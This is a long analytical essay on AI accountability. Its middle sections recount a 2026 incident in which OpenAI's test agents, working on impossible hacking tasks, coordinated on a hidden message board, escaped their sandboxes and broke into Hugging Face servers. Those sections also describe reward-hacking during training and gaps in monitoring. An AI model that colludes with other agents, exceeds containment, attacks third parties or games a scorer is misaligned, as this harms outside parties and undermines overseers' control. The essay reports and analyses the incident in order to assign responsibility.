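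Amodei's essay fits the reasoning of the new scaling policy, because most of what he asked for requires others to act too. A company that sincerely wanted to slow down but would lose too much by doing so alone would write such an essay, but so would one that wanted to hold back its rivals. Anthropic's commitment to admit evaluators is better evidence of the company's intentions, since it made that commitment without waiting for anyone else.

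Anthropic came under a new pressure on 19 November, when it listed its shares on the Nasdaq and raised $81.3 billion, which Adevărul describes as the most any company has raised in a listing. The shares, sold at $83, closed that day at $97.17. They were trading at around $88 early the next morning, according to Freedom Bunker. New shares often swing in price, so this shows little about the dispute with the Pentagon. But when Anthropic delays a model or refuses a customer, its leaders will now see within hours what investors think of the decision.

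### Which arrangements have changed a decision

Legal duties have changed at least one large decision. OpenAI gave up its plan to end the nonprofit's control after talking to officials who could have taken it to court. Newer AI laws require less. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, make developers publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, but a company can comply and still release a model that worries its own staff. Governments can also use legal power against a company's restraint, as the Pentagon did to Anthropic with procurement law.

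Companies' own rules have also had some effect. Anthropic says it developed its filters for questions about chemical and biological weapons to comply with the old scaling policy, and it switched on the full set of safeguards in May 2025. It could do this alone and at reasonable cost. The parts of the policy it abandoned were mostly those that might have been very expensive or impossible. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post that enthusiastically defends the new version, concedes that neither version could have kept risks low on a voluntary basis. In a discussion of the post on another forum, a critic argued that the condition that mattered had always been whether Anthropic's leaders thought a pause was a good idea.

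Outside evaluation is still largely promised rather than done. OpenAI and Anthropic had only just agreed in September to admit outside evaluators, and it isn't yet clear that one has changed a release. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* requires an outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information, and the company decides whether both conditions hold. When it published the policy, none of its models met them. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they may publish their disagreements, which could embarrass it, but the chief executive and the official in charge of the policy still make the decision. The terms of review can also change quickly, since a later edition (2026) lists four further versions between April and July.

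Boards have real powers but a poor record of enforcing their decisions. OpenAI's directors removed Altman, but he was back within a week. It is not publicly clear whether the OpenAI foundation's safety committee has ever halted a release. At Anthropic, if the case for going ahead rests largely on the claim that rivals are dangerous anyway, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust have to approve it. The Trust is an outside body that Anthropic set up to help choose its directors. Requiring approval here is sensible, because a company under competitive pressure will find the argument very tempting. But the check will be unproven until one of those bodies refuses and the company complies.

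## Who is responsible for harm that nobody intended

Nobody at OpenAI decided to carry out the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, so no board or outside evaluator had a chance to veto it. Kaplan attributed the attack to incompetence and negligence, while others took it as a sign of what rogue machines will do. On 26 August, OpenAI and a team of outside investigators each published a report with enough detail to check both interpretations.

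### What the agents did

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. It used a benchmark called ExploitGym, in which each task gives an AI agent a program with a known weakness. The agent must use that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag", which proves that it broke in. The instructions forbade the agent to get the flag any other way. Each agent had its own sealed-off virtual computer, with no direct internet connection and no approved way to contact the other agents. OpenAI explained in its technical report that it had switched off some of the safeguards that protect its public products so that the results would show the models' full ability.

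Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what happened next. They work for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study dangerous behaviour in AI, and they spent six days at OpenAI. The company had launched tens of thousands of agents. Some of them, usually those with impossible tasks, looked for ways to cheat and found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared internal service. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way in five days. They reached the internet, found login details that Hugging Face users had left exposed, and broke in. About 700 took part in the attack.

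According to OpenAI, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers between 11 and 13 July and copied four private collections of code. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and connected it to the break-in the next day.

The reports differ about the motive. OpenAI wrote that the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents had already worked out how to produce the flags, but expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 said they wanted information about the scorer and 89 said they wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts, so the two accounts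 overlap considerably. An AI model classified the agents' reasons, and the investigators had no time to check its labels closely. OpenAI's scorer did not check how agents obtained the flags, so an agent could have passed by submitting the flag it already had, and the attack could not have improved its score.

Neither report found any wish to hurt Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But agents often acknowledged in the reasoning they wrote while working that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part. In roughly 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

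### Removing one cause at a time

Lawyers often test whether something caused a harm by asking whether the harm would have happened without it. The attack on Hugging Face had at least five possible causes.

An agent that stopped when it got stuck would not have looked for a way out. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board when they were allowed more reasoning, and that training had sometimes rewarded them for getting round obstacles improperly. For example, one agent broke into the place where a reference answer was stored, copied it and got a good score. Such probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model. This evidence comes only from OpenAI, because the outside team's remit excluded how training had produced the behaviour. The Decoder reported that METR had wanted such inquiries to cover training too.

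The design of the test gave many agents a reason to cheat. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, yet those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Far fewer agents would have had a reason to cheat if the tasks had been solvable, or if agents had received credit for reporting a broken one.

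*Weak containment* is the clearest of the five, since agents that could not reach the internet could not have attacked Hugging Face. But no single gap was essential. OpenAI closed one in early July, and the agents found another within days. The attack also depended on weaknesses at Hugging Face and on users who had left their login details in public.

*Haste.* OpenAI had several warnings:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission.
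- On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using such a board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it.
- On 5 July, after the shared service had crashed, staff discovered that somebody or something had gained administrator-level control of it.
- On 7 July, after repairs, OpenAI resumed its cyber tests.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summed this up as a failure to notice and act on the signs. A longer pause might have prevented the attack, but only if OpenAI had used it to find out what the agents had been doing. The leaders who handled the July compromise did not know how important the message board was. Neither report explains why the tests resumed so soon, so poor communication may have been more to blame than haste.

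*The agents' own choices.* If every agent had refused, as a few did, there would have been no attack. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined in. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one agent that wrote that it should not harm real systems, then went ahead after another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The agents' choices depended partly on people's choices. In later experiments, OpenAI found that the standard instructions and software around ChatGPT could make models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym.

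Suppose that each of the five factors really was necessary. Removing any one of them would have prevented all of the harm, so each accounts for 100% of it and together they account for 500%. Asking what share was due to people and what share to machines therefore makes no more sense than asking how much of a field's area is due to its length. We can still ask who could have changed each factor and what that would have taken. People at OpenAI could have changed all five in advance, at least to some degree. This supports the critics who blame the company, though the reason to change the factors was what the machines might do.

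### What the wider counts show

People who try to sort AI risks by cause face the same problem on a larger scale. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) describes a database of 1,725 risks from 74 documents. The team added nine documents in December 2025 for Version 4, the current edition (MIT AI Risk Initiative, *Repository Update*, 2025). They tried to classify each risk by whether a human or an AI causes it, whether the cause is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after release, and succeeded for 1,480 of them.

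The database's best-known figures come from its first version, from August 2024, which listed 777 risks. According to MIT Sloan, it attributed 51% of them to AI and 34% to humans, and classed 35% as intentional and 37% as unintentional. The rest were unclear or fitted neither category. The database has more than doubled in size since then, so these shares are a poor guide to the current edition.

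Even up-to-date shares would not show how much harm AI does by itself, because the repository counts descriptions of risks in documents. If ten reports describe an AI that seizes power and one describes biased hiring software, the first risk may get ten entries and the second only one, even though no AI has seized power and the software may already have rejected thousands of people. A high share for AI mainly shows what the people who write such documents worry about.

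The categories also fit the Hugging Face attack awkwardly. A coder could record the cause as "AI" by looking at the break-in, or as "human" by looking at the decision to resume testing. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* defines an intentional cause as "an expected outcome from pursuing a goal". The agents were pursuing a goal and expected to get in, but OpenAI did not expect them to. The coder could therefore classify the attack as intentional or unintentional, depending on whose goal they consider.

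The AI Incident Database is closer to a record of harm, because it collects reports of actual events. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* applies the repository's categories to these incidents. The most common purpose of the systems involved is making deepfake videos, which suggests that much of what gets reported is deliberate misuse by people. But a faked video of a politician makes the news more easily than a bank's software wrongly refusing a loan. Each incident also counts once whatever its size, so an attack by 700 agents counts the same as a single fake advertisement.

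Language models assign the tracker's labels. The *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compares several models' labels with those agreed on by two human reviewers. The comparison can show whether a model classifies incidents as people do, but it cannot correct for unreported incidents.

*The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, used the database to examine how harm comes about. It separates intentional mechanisms, such as misuse, from unintentional ones, such as AI failures and failures of human oversight. These categories are more useful for prevention than a single label for the culprit, though the Hugging Face attack would still fit at least two of them.

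### Many hands

Finding the causes of a harm does not settle who deserves blame for it. People usually blame someone only if that person had some control over the harm and knew, or should have known, that it might happen. In a large organisation, perhaps nobody meets both conditions.

So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in 1980. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s because of faulty software, missing safety devices and poor responses to complaints.

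Many people also contributed to the Hugging Face attack. One group trained the model, and others chose the test, ran the shared service, answered the June alert and approved the restart. Each could say, perhaps truthfully, that the attack would not have happened if somebody else had done their job. The team that saw the message board in May was not in charge of the response in July, and the leaders who were in charge did not appreciate what the board meant.

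Thompson thought that each person should answer for their own contribution, and that having many colleagues does not reduce anyone's responsibility. He rejected blaming whoever is at the top, because that ignores what that person could have known, and blaming everyone equally, because that lets the worst offenders hide among the rest. In 2014 he added that organisations should make particular people responsible for finding and repairing the structures that allow such failures. At OpenAI, this would mean giving someone the job of making sure that a warning in May reached whoever restarted the tests in July.

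Another answer is to hold the company itself responsible. The philosopher Christian List thinks an organisation can count as an agent if it has its own procedures for forming judgements and acting on them. OpenAI has such procedures, and it could have noticed that they were failing. But blaming only the company might give the people inside it no reason to behave differently, so this answer works best alongside Thompson's.

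Nissenbaum also warned that people in computing excuse failures by treating faults as inevitable. OpenAI attributed the attack to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. The combination may have been rare, but not all of its parts were surprising. ExploitGym's creators had said that some tasks might be impossible, OpenAI valued persistence, and its staff had seen the messages.

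### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a deeper problem, which he called the responsibility gap. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control its behaviour well enough.
2. The makers and operators of a machine that learns cannot always do this, because its behaviour comes partly from what it has learned.
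3. The machine cannot be responsible either.
4. So for some of the harm it does, nobody is responsible.

When many people work on a system, it can be hard to identify who is at fault for a harm. In a true responsibility gap, nobody is at fault, even if one engineer did all the work and kept perfect records.

People can usually be blamed for harm without having foreseen its details. A man whose dog has got through his fence twice should expect it to get out again, even if he doesn't know which neighbour it will bite. Nobody at OpenAI could have predicted that an agent would attack Hugging Face on 11 July to learn about a check that did not exist, but by then OpenAI's agents had already reached the internet without permission and taken control of an internal service. The events of May are a better candidate for a responsibility gap, because the message board was new then. Even so, researchers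 had known for a decade that AI systems find unintended ways to score well.

Step 3 might be wrong, because the agents could state reasons against the attack and some acted on them, for instance by refusing to email a dataset's owner on the grounds that it would be manipulative. This looks a little like moral judgement, but it's unclear what blaming the agents would achieve. They cannot compensate Hugging Face, and their developer can retrain a model without deciding whether it is guilty. Blaming them might also make people less careful about the next test.

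### Negligence and the duties of a role

Critics of Matthias reply that he asks for too much foresight. A person can be to blame for harm they neither intended nor expected if they failed to take reasonable care. The American judge Learned Hand gave a well-known test for this in 1947. Someone is careless if they skip a precaution whose cost, *B*, is less than the probability of harm, *P*, multiplied by its size, *L*:

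*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose, using invented figures, that delaying the tests by a week would have cost $2 million and an escape would do $50 million of damage. If the chance of escape is 1%, the expected damage is $500,000, which is less than the cost of delay, so going ahead passes the negligence test. If the chance is 10%, the expected damage is $5 million, and going ahead is negligent. The warnings matter because they should have raised *P*, the estimated chance of escape.

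People's roles give them additional duties. A passer-by has no duty to check the locks on a laboratory that stores smallpox, but its safety officer does. If checking a door was her job, saying she didn't know it was broken amounts to admitting that she failed to do that job. A company that switches off safeguards to measure how dangerous its AI agents can be has taken on a similar duty to contain them.

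OpenAI came close to accepting this. It wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in a blog post published the same day that they "should have". Only the second wording implies that somebody fell short. OpenAI also already used AI to monitor the reasoning of many models in training and internal coding work, but did not take this precaution in these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This probably makes the monitors look slightly better than they are, because OpenAI had improved its methods after studying the attack.

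Negligence seems to cover most of this case. It would not cover a company that took every reasonable precaution and still caused a disaster. Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp argued in 2023 that even such a disaster leaves no responsibility gap, because either somebody is indirectly to blame, such as a designer or a regulator, or the harm is blameless, as some accidents are. They think the real problem is a control gap, in which a machine is riskier than is morally acceptable. This moves attention to the decision to run the machine at all. If OpenAI could not tell whether its agents would stay contained, that hardly excuses running so many of them.

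Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021) add that, besides there being no one to blame, people may be unable to explain a system's behaviour to those it affects or to the public, and engineers may not feel obliged to prevent harm. OpenAI did fairly well at explaining, since it published a long report and let outsiders examine the transcripts. But the outsiders needed six days and about $400,000 worth of computing, and they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. They could not rule out that it had misled them. So even a company that is willing to explain its system's behaviour may depend on machines it has reason to distrust.

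### The person nearest the machine

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worried more that the wrong person would be blamed than that nobody would. She called this problem the *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A person who had little control over an automated system takes the blame for the harm, which protects the system and its makers.

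After the Uber crash of 2018, prosecutors decided not to charge the company, whose engineers had switched off the emergency brake. They did charge the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, so she was partly to blame, but she was also the last safeguard in a system that others had made less safe.

The OpenAI staff on call on 27 June gave advice that now looks badly mistaken, so it would be easy to blame them for letting the agents out. But they had not designed the test or trained the models, and it isn't clear that anyone had told them what the team in May had seen.

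OpenAI's new procedures could make such a job fairer or leave the person doing it more exposed to blame. In the most severe cases, staff must now pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. Nobody could properly understand the work of a thousand agents in that time. The rule protects the person on call if confusion leads to a pause, as it requires. But if managers complain about each unnecessary pause and blame that person for each missed attack, the company will have made that person a crumple zone.

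### What the law requires

The law has several ways to make someone pay for harm even when it is unclear whom to blame, but some of them fit the Hugging Face attack badly. Hugging Face reported the break-in to law enforcement before it knew who was behind it. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed there had been "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. American hacking laws generally apply only when someone accessed a computer knowingly or intentionally, and no person at OpenAI seems to have done so.

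A civil claim for negligence would not require that intention. California, where OpenAI is based, has also barred the legal version of Matthias's argument. Since January 2026, a company there that develops, modifies or uses AI cannot defend itself by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The company can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else shared the fault.

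The European Union has gone further for consumers. Its new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and expressly counts software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. The damage can include medically recognised psychological harm. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. They may also presume a defect if the claimant has shown that one is likely and the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove.

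Makers can usually avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time, although member states may restrict this defence. So where the defence applies, something like a responsibility gap remains. The directive would not have helped Hugging Face, because only individuals can claim under it and OpenAI had never put the research model on the market.

In the United States, the most important cases so far concern chatbots. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. The company argued that its chatbots' words were protected speech, but in May 2025 the judge declined to dismiss the case on that ground and allowed claims that the app was a defective product. In August 2025 the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI over his suicide, accusing it of releasing GPT-4o without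 enough safety testing. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that he had misused ChatGPT and that it had repeatedly directed him to seek help.

Both families' claims were about people's decisions on design, testing and warnings. Neither family had to claim that anyone at the companies, or a chatbot, wanted a child to die. Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle her case in January 2026. A settlement can compensate a family, but it doesn't produce a ruling on how safe a chatbot has to be.

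## Whose values designers should use

A court can find that a chatbot was unsafe, but it will seldom say which values the designers should have given it. Even if designers' values matter and training can pass them on, "use human values" would be a poor instruction to a designer, because people disagree about values, and even one person's words, wishes and interests can conflict.

### One request and four answers

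Tom is tired, so he tells the AI agent that runs his calendar to cancel everything on Saturday. He has three things booked. One is a football match that he has forgotten about and would love to see. Another is a hospital scan, which he has already cancelled twice because he is afraid of the result. He has also promised to drive his neighbour to her sister's funeral. What the agent does depends on what its designers want it to follow:

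- If it follows his instructions, it cancels all three.
- If it follows his wishes, it keeps the match.
- If it follows his interests, it keeps the match and the scan.
- If it follows morality, it keeps the lift, because he promised and his neighbour has no other way to get there. The match and the scan are largely his own business.

These distinctions come from *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, which Gabriel (2020) wrote at the AI company DeepMind. He also divided wishes into what a person means, what their behaviour suggests they prefer, and what they would want if they were rational and informed. Tom's behaviour suggests he would rather skip the scan, but he might want to go if he knew how treatable the illness is when doctors catch it early.

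Gabriel found problems with each option. Following instructions literally can go wrong, as when an agent trained to score points in a boat-racing game went in circles collecting them and never finished the race. Behaviour is ambiguous. Tom's two cancellations, for example, could reflect a fear of hospitals, a busy month or a belief that scans are useless. Preferences can be malicious even when people are well informed, and deprived people may have learned to ask for little. Interests aren't enough either, because stealing may be in somebody's interest. According to *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), developers still relied heavily on preferences, such as what users click on.

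Gabriel preferred principles that combine several of these, such as John Stuart Mill's rule that people may do as they like unless they harm someone else. Under this rule the agent would let Tom skip the scan. Whether it would let him abandon his neighbour depends on whether missing a funeral counts as harm, so somebody still has to make a moral judgement.

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) argues that Gabriel's definition of values is too vague to use, and proposes defining them as "criteria, used in choice, which are not merely instrumental". A researcher could ask people who kept an inconvenient promise what they paid attention to when choosing, and one might say she wanted to be someone her neighbours could rely on. This definition makes values easier to collect, but it doesn't tell a designer what to do when two people's criteria conflict.

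### Whether there are moral facts

Metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and whether they can be true, affects what designers should do about such conflicts.

If there are moral facts, designers can be wrong about them, and a model trained to share their views perfectly would share their errors. Asking more people helps only if those people are fairly reliable. Suppose 101 people vote independently on a moral question. If each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If a common prejudice lowers each person's chance to 40%, the majority will be right only about 2% of the time. People who believe in moral facts therefore have a strong reason to keep a model's values easy to correct. Gabriel similarly warned against tying AI too closely to present morality, since past societies accepted serious injustices.

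Gabriel also thought that finding the moral truth would not be enough. Following the political philosopher John Rawls, he argued that reasonable people will keep disagreeing about how to live whatever the evidence, so building one moral doctrine into AI would impose it on everyone else. Someone sure of a moral fact might reply that imposing it is sometimes right. For example, nobody should have waited for slaveholders to agree before freeing slaves. Gabriel could accept this for the worst cases, because he thought AI may need constraints against oppressive practices even where those practices are popular.

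If morality is relative to a culture, a company with users all over the world needs a reason to prefer one culture's standards. For example, if a 25-year-old woman asks a chatbot whether she may take a job abroad when her parents want her to stay nearby, some cultures would stress her duty to them and others her freedom. Following local opinion would not settle the question if she lives in Toronto and her parents grew up in Seoul. Gabriel points out that following local opinion everywhere would also risk letting whoever governs a territory decide how people there use AI.

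The company could choose one standard for everybody, but if relativism is right, it can't defend that standard as truer than others. It might say that most of its users already accept the standard, or that the rest can live with it. Tolerance isn't a neutral reason either, because some cultures value it much more than others.

The third view makes agreement the aim, so a fair procedure matters more than the truth. This was Gabriel's own position, and he called the problem of alignment "political not metaphysical". *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) makes a related point, that research had mostly considered one person directing one machine, although the choice of principles affects everyone. Gabriel discussed several procedures, none of which is easy to use:

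- Designers could look for principles that people already share for different reasons, such as human rights. Most people endorse a right not to suffer violence, but fewer agree on a right to food or health care. A review of 84 AI ethics codes, which Gabriel cites, found them converging on words like "fairness" while disagreeing about what the words require. Companies had written the largest share of the codes, and Africa and Latin America had contributed few.
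- They could ask what people would choose if they didn't know their own beliefs or position in society. Gabriel thinks such people would probably want safe AI, and perhaps AI that benefits the worst-off. But these people are imaginary, so somebody real has to say what they would choose.
- They could let people vote.

Voting has a well-known difficulty, which a small example can show. Three people are deciding what a chatbot should do when a user asks whether it is wrong to eat meat:

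| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana** | Give an opinion | Present both sides | Decline to answer |
| **Ben** | Present both sides | Decline to answer | Give an opinion |
| **Cara** | Decline to answer | Give an opinion | Present both sides |

Two of the three prefer giving an opinion to presenting both sides, two prefer presenting both sides to declining, and two prefer declining to giving an opinion. Whichever option they pick, a majority prefers another. If they vote first between giving an opinion and presenting both sides, then put the winner against declining, declining wins. If they start with presenting both sides against declining, giving an opinion wins. Whoever sets the order of the votes can therefore choose the result. Real groups don't always divide like this, but the person who writes the questions often has a good deal of influence.

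The appeal to fair procedure also rests on a moral claim, though it needs fewer moral assumptions than a full moral theory does. Gabriel began from the conviction that people are free and equal, and someone who thinks that scripture or a ruling party should settle moral questions may reject that.

### A morality that a few people choose

Pope Leo XIV argues in his encyclical that a "more moral AI" is not enough if only a few people determine its morality. He asks for political involvement "capable of slowing things down when everything is accelerating", so that communities can still take part and ask questions.

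He could mean that the few may choose badly, or that they have no right to choose for everyone even if they choose well. Hiring wiser designers would address only the first objection. The second is close to the worry about concentrated power, and it would apply to a company however good its staff were.

Leo believes in moral facts, and he can consistently deny that a company may decide what they are for everybody, because he calls truth "a common good and not the property of those with power". He still needs to say what should happen if communities take part, ask their questions and choose something he thinks is wrong.

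Developers reply that somebody has to choose. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that models often work where there is no single moral answer everyone can agree on, and that intelligence alone doesn't settle the trade-offs. In one of its examples, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, and OpenAI wants the model to write it without asking the user to justify the business. Any response, including a refusal, would take a side. An anti-smoking campaigner might find it appalling that the model wrote the plan, while a lecture would annoy people who think a legal business is the user's own affair.

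OpenAI tries to limit how much it decides by making most of the rules in its Model Spec defaults that users or deployers can change. This works reasonably well when the answer affects only the person asking, though many people will never change a default. It doesn't help a customer whose insurance claim a clerk rejects on a model's advice, since she can't change the insurer's settings.

The developers also point out that people can criticise a published default. In *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), OpenAI gave this as its reason for releasing the first draft. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a commentary on that draft, argues that publishing even a bad document helps, because readers can tell whether a strange answer was intended and can ask for specific changes.

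That is a real advantage, but it informs outsiders about the rules without giving them a vote on them. Neumann and colleagues describe how Anthropic's instructions to Claude changed within months from allowing some creative writing on sexual or violent themes to prohibiting graphic versions of it. Anthropic publishes these instructions, so anyone who compared the versions could see the change. At OpenAI, any employee can propose a change to the Model Spec, and people from several departments approve the final text.

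### Value sensitive design

Since the 1990s, designers have had a method for taking other people's values into account. Batya Friedman and her colleagues at the University of Washington developed value sensitive design, which combines three kinds of investigation. For software that advises an insurance clerk, they might go like this:

- In the *conceptual* investigation, the designers work out whom the software affects and what is at stake. The list includes customers, who never touch it, as well as clerks. The designers also have to say what they mean by a word like "fair".
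- In the *empirical* investigation, they study those people, for example by asking rejected customers whether they understood the decision.
- In the *technical* investigation, they examine how the software's features help or hinder the values they have found. If it gives only a score, a clerk can't explain a refusal, so they might make it list its reasons.

The designers move back and forth between the three, since an interview may reveal a value they hadn't listed. The method helps them find people they would otherwise forget, but it is less helpful when those people want incompatible things. For example, customers may want detailed reasons, while the insurer fears they will help fraudsters.

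It is also hard to tell how much difference the method makes in practice. Sinlapanuntakul, Dangol and colleagues (2026), in *How Designers Envision Value-Oriented AI Design Concepts with Generative AI*, call the method contested and unevenly adopted. They had 18 designers each pick one value and spend 20 minutes using generative AI to invent an AI product around it, but did not run the full method. The designers were better at noticing possible harms than at saying how a product would fulfil the value they had picked.

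A related project, *Developing an AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit* (Sinlapanuntakul, Moon and colleagues, 2026), produced 24 cards that prompt designers to consider a value alongside a potential harm. Thirty designers surveyed about the first version liked its content, but it was on a website separate from their usual software. The team moved it into a program that designers already use and studied how 12 designers worked with it. Those designers found it clear and valuable. Both projects stopped at early ideas, so no product changed, and the designers alone decided what to do about what they noticed.

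### Asking the public

In 2023, Anthropic and a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, asked about 1,000 American adults to help draft principles for a chatbot. Participants proposed more than 1,100 statements online and cast about 38,000 votes on one another's proposals. The organisers kept statements that had support across the main opinion groups, merged similar ones and turned the result into a constitution. It shared about half of its concepts and values with Anthropic's own constitution, but put more weight on objectivity and accessibility.

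Anthropic then trained one small model on each version. The two models performed about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people found them about equally helpful and harmless, but the one trained on the public's principles showed less social bias. However, keeping only what both sides accepted removed some of the hardest questions, where designers most need guidance, such as whether the common good should come before individual liberty.

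In 2024 Anthropic added only one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. Anthropic chose which principle to take, and its staff later wrote the much longer constitution of January 2026.

In *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI showed people examples instead of asking them for principles. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each looked at 5 to 20 requests on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each and gave their reasons. An AI model ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec. People agreed with its ranking about 80% of the time. Disagreement clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

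The 80% is encouraging but hard to interpret. If it counts pairs of answers, guessing would score 50%. The ranking model was also trained on data about human preferences, so it may have applied the document in the way people would like. The average could also include a dissatisfied minority. If nine people in ten agreed with the ranking 85% of the time and the tenth only 35%, the average would still be 80%.

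OpenAI's researchers and an AI model then turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and the company's internal reviewers decided which to adopt. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), one clarification allowed political content on any topic if it was written for a broad or unspecified audience. OpenAI did not adopt two other changes that many participants wanted. It rejected political content tailored more closely to particular audiences, because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale, and postponed erotica for consenting adults until it had done more research.

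The first refusal seems right, because a participant who sees one persuasive message can't tell how ten million of them would affect an election. OpenAI acknowledges that people judged the answers in isolation, without weighing such trade-offs. But the company alone decided whether its reason for overruling the public was good enough. It also chose the questions, and it did not ask the participants afterward whether the final changes matched what they had meant.

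In a 2026 study, Neumann and colleagues examined users' views of system prompts, the instructions a model receives before a conversation begins. They sorted real prompts by topic, then surveyed 109 people about them. Participants prioritized privacy and freedom from bias, and an overwhelming majority wanted to know what the prompts said. They also wanted some control, but how much and what kind depended on the instruction's topic. The study was academic research, so it did not bind any company or change any product.

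The margin of error is about 9 percentage points for a random sample of 109 people and about 3 for a random sample of 1,000. Adding participants would shrink that margin but would not make a sample representative. For example, OpenAI's participants had to be able to read English, which excludes most people in the world. A survey of chatbot users, however large, will also miss people who never use a chatbot but may be affected by one.

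To meet Leo's objection, a company would probably have to let other people make some decisions it could not overrule, perhaps on how its model handles disputed political questions. Those decisions would need limits, since a majority might vote for a model that insults a minority, and the people deciding would need more time than it takes to rank a few answers. Ireland did something similar with abortion. Its Citizens' Assembly, with 99 members chosen at random, spent five weekends on the subject before recommending a change to the constitution. The assembly could only advise, but in 2018 the government put a change to voters in a binding referendum.
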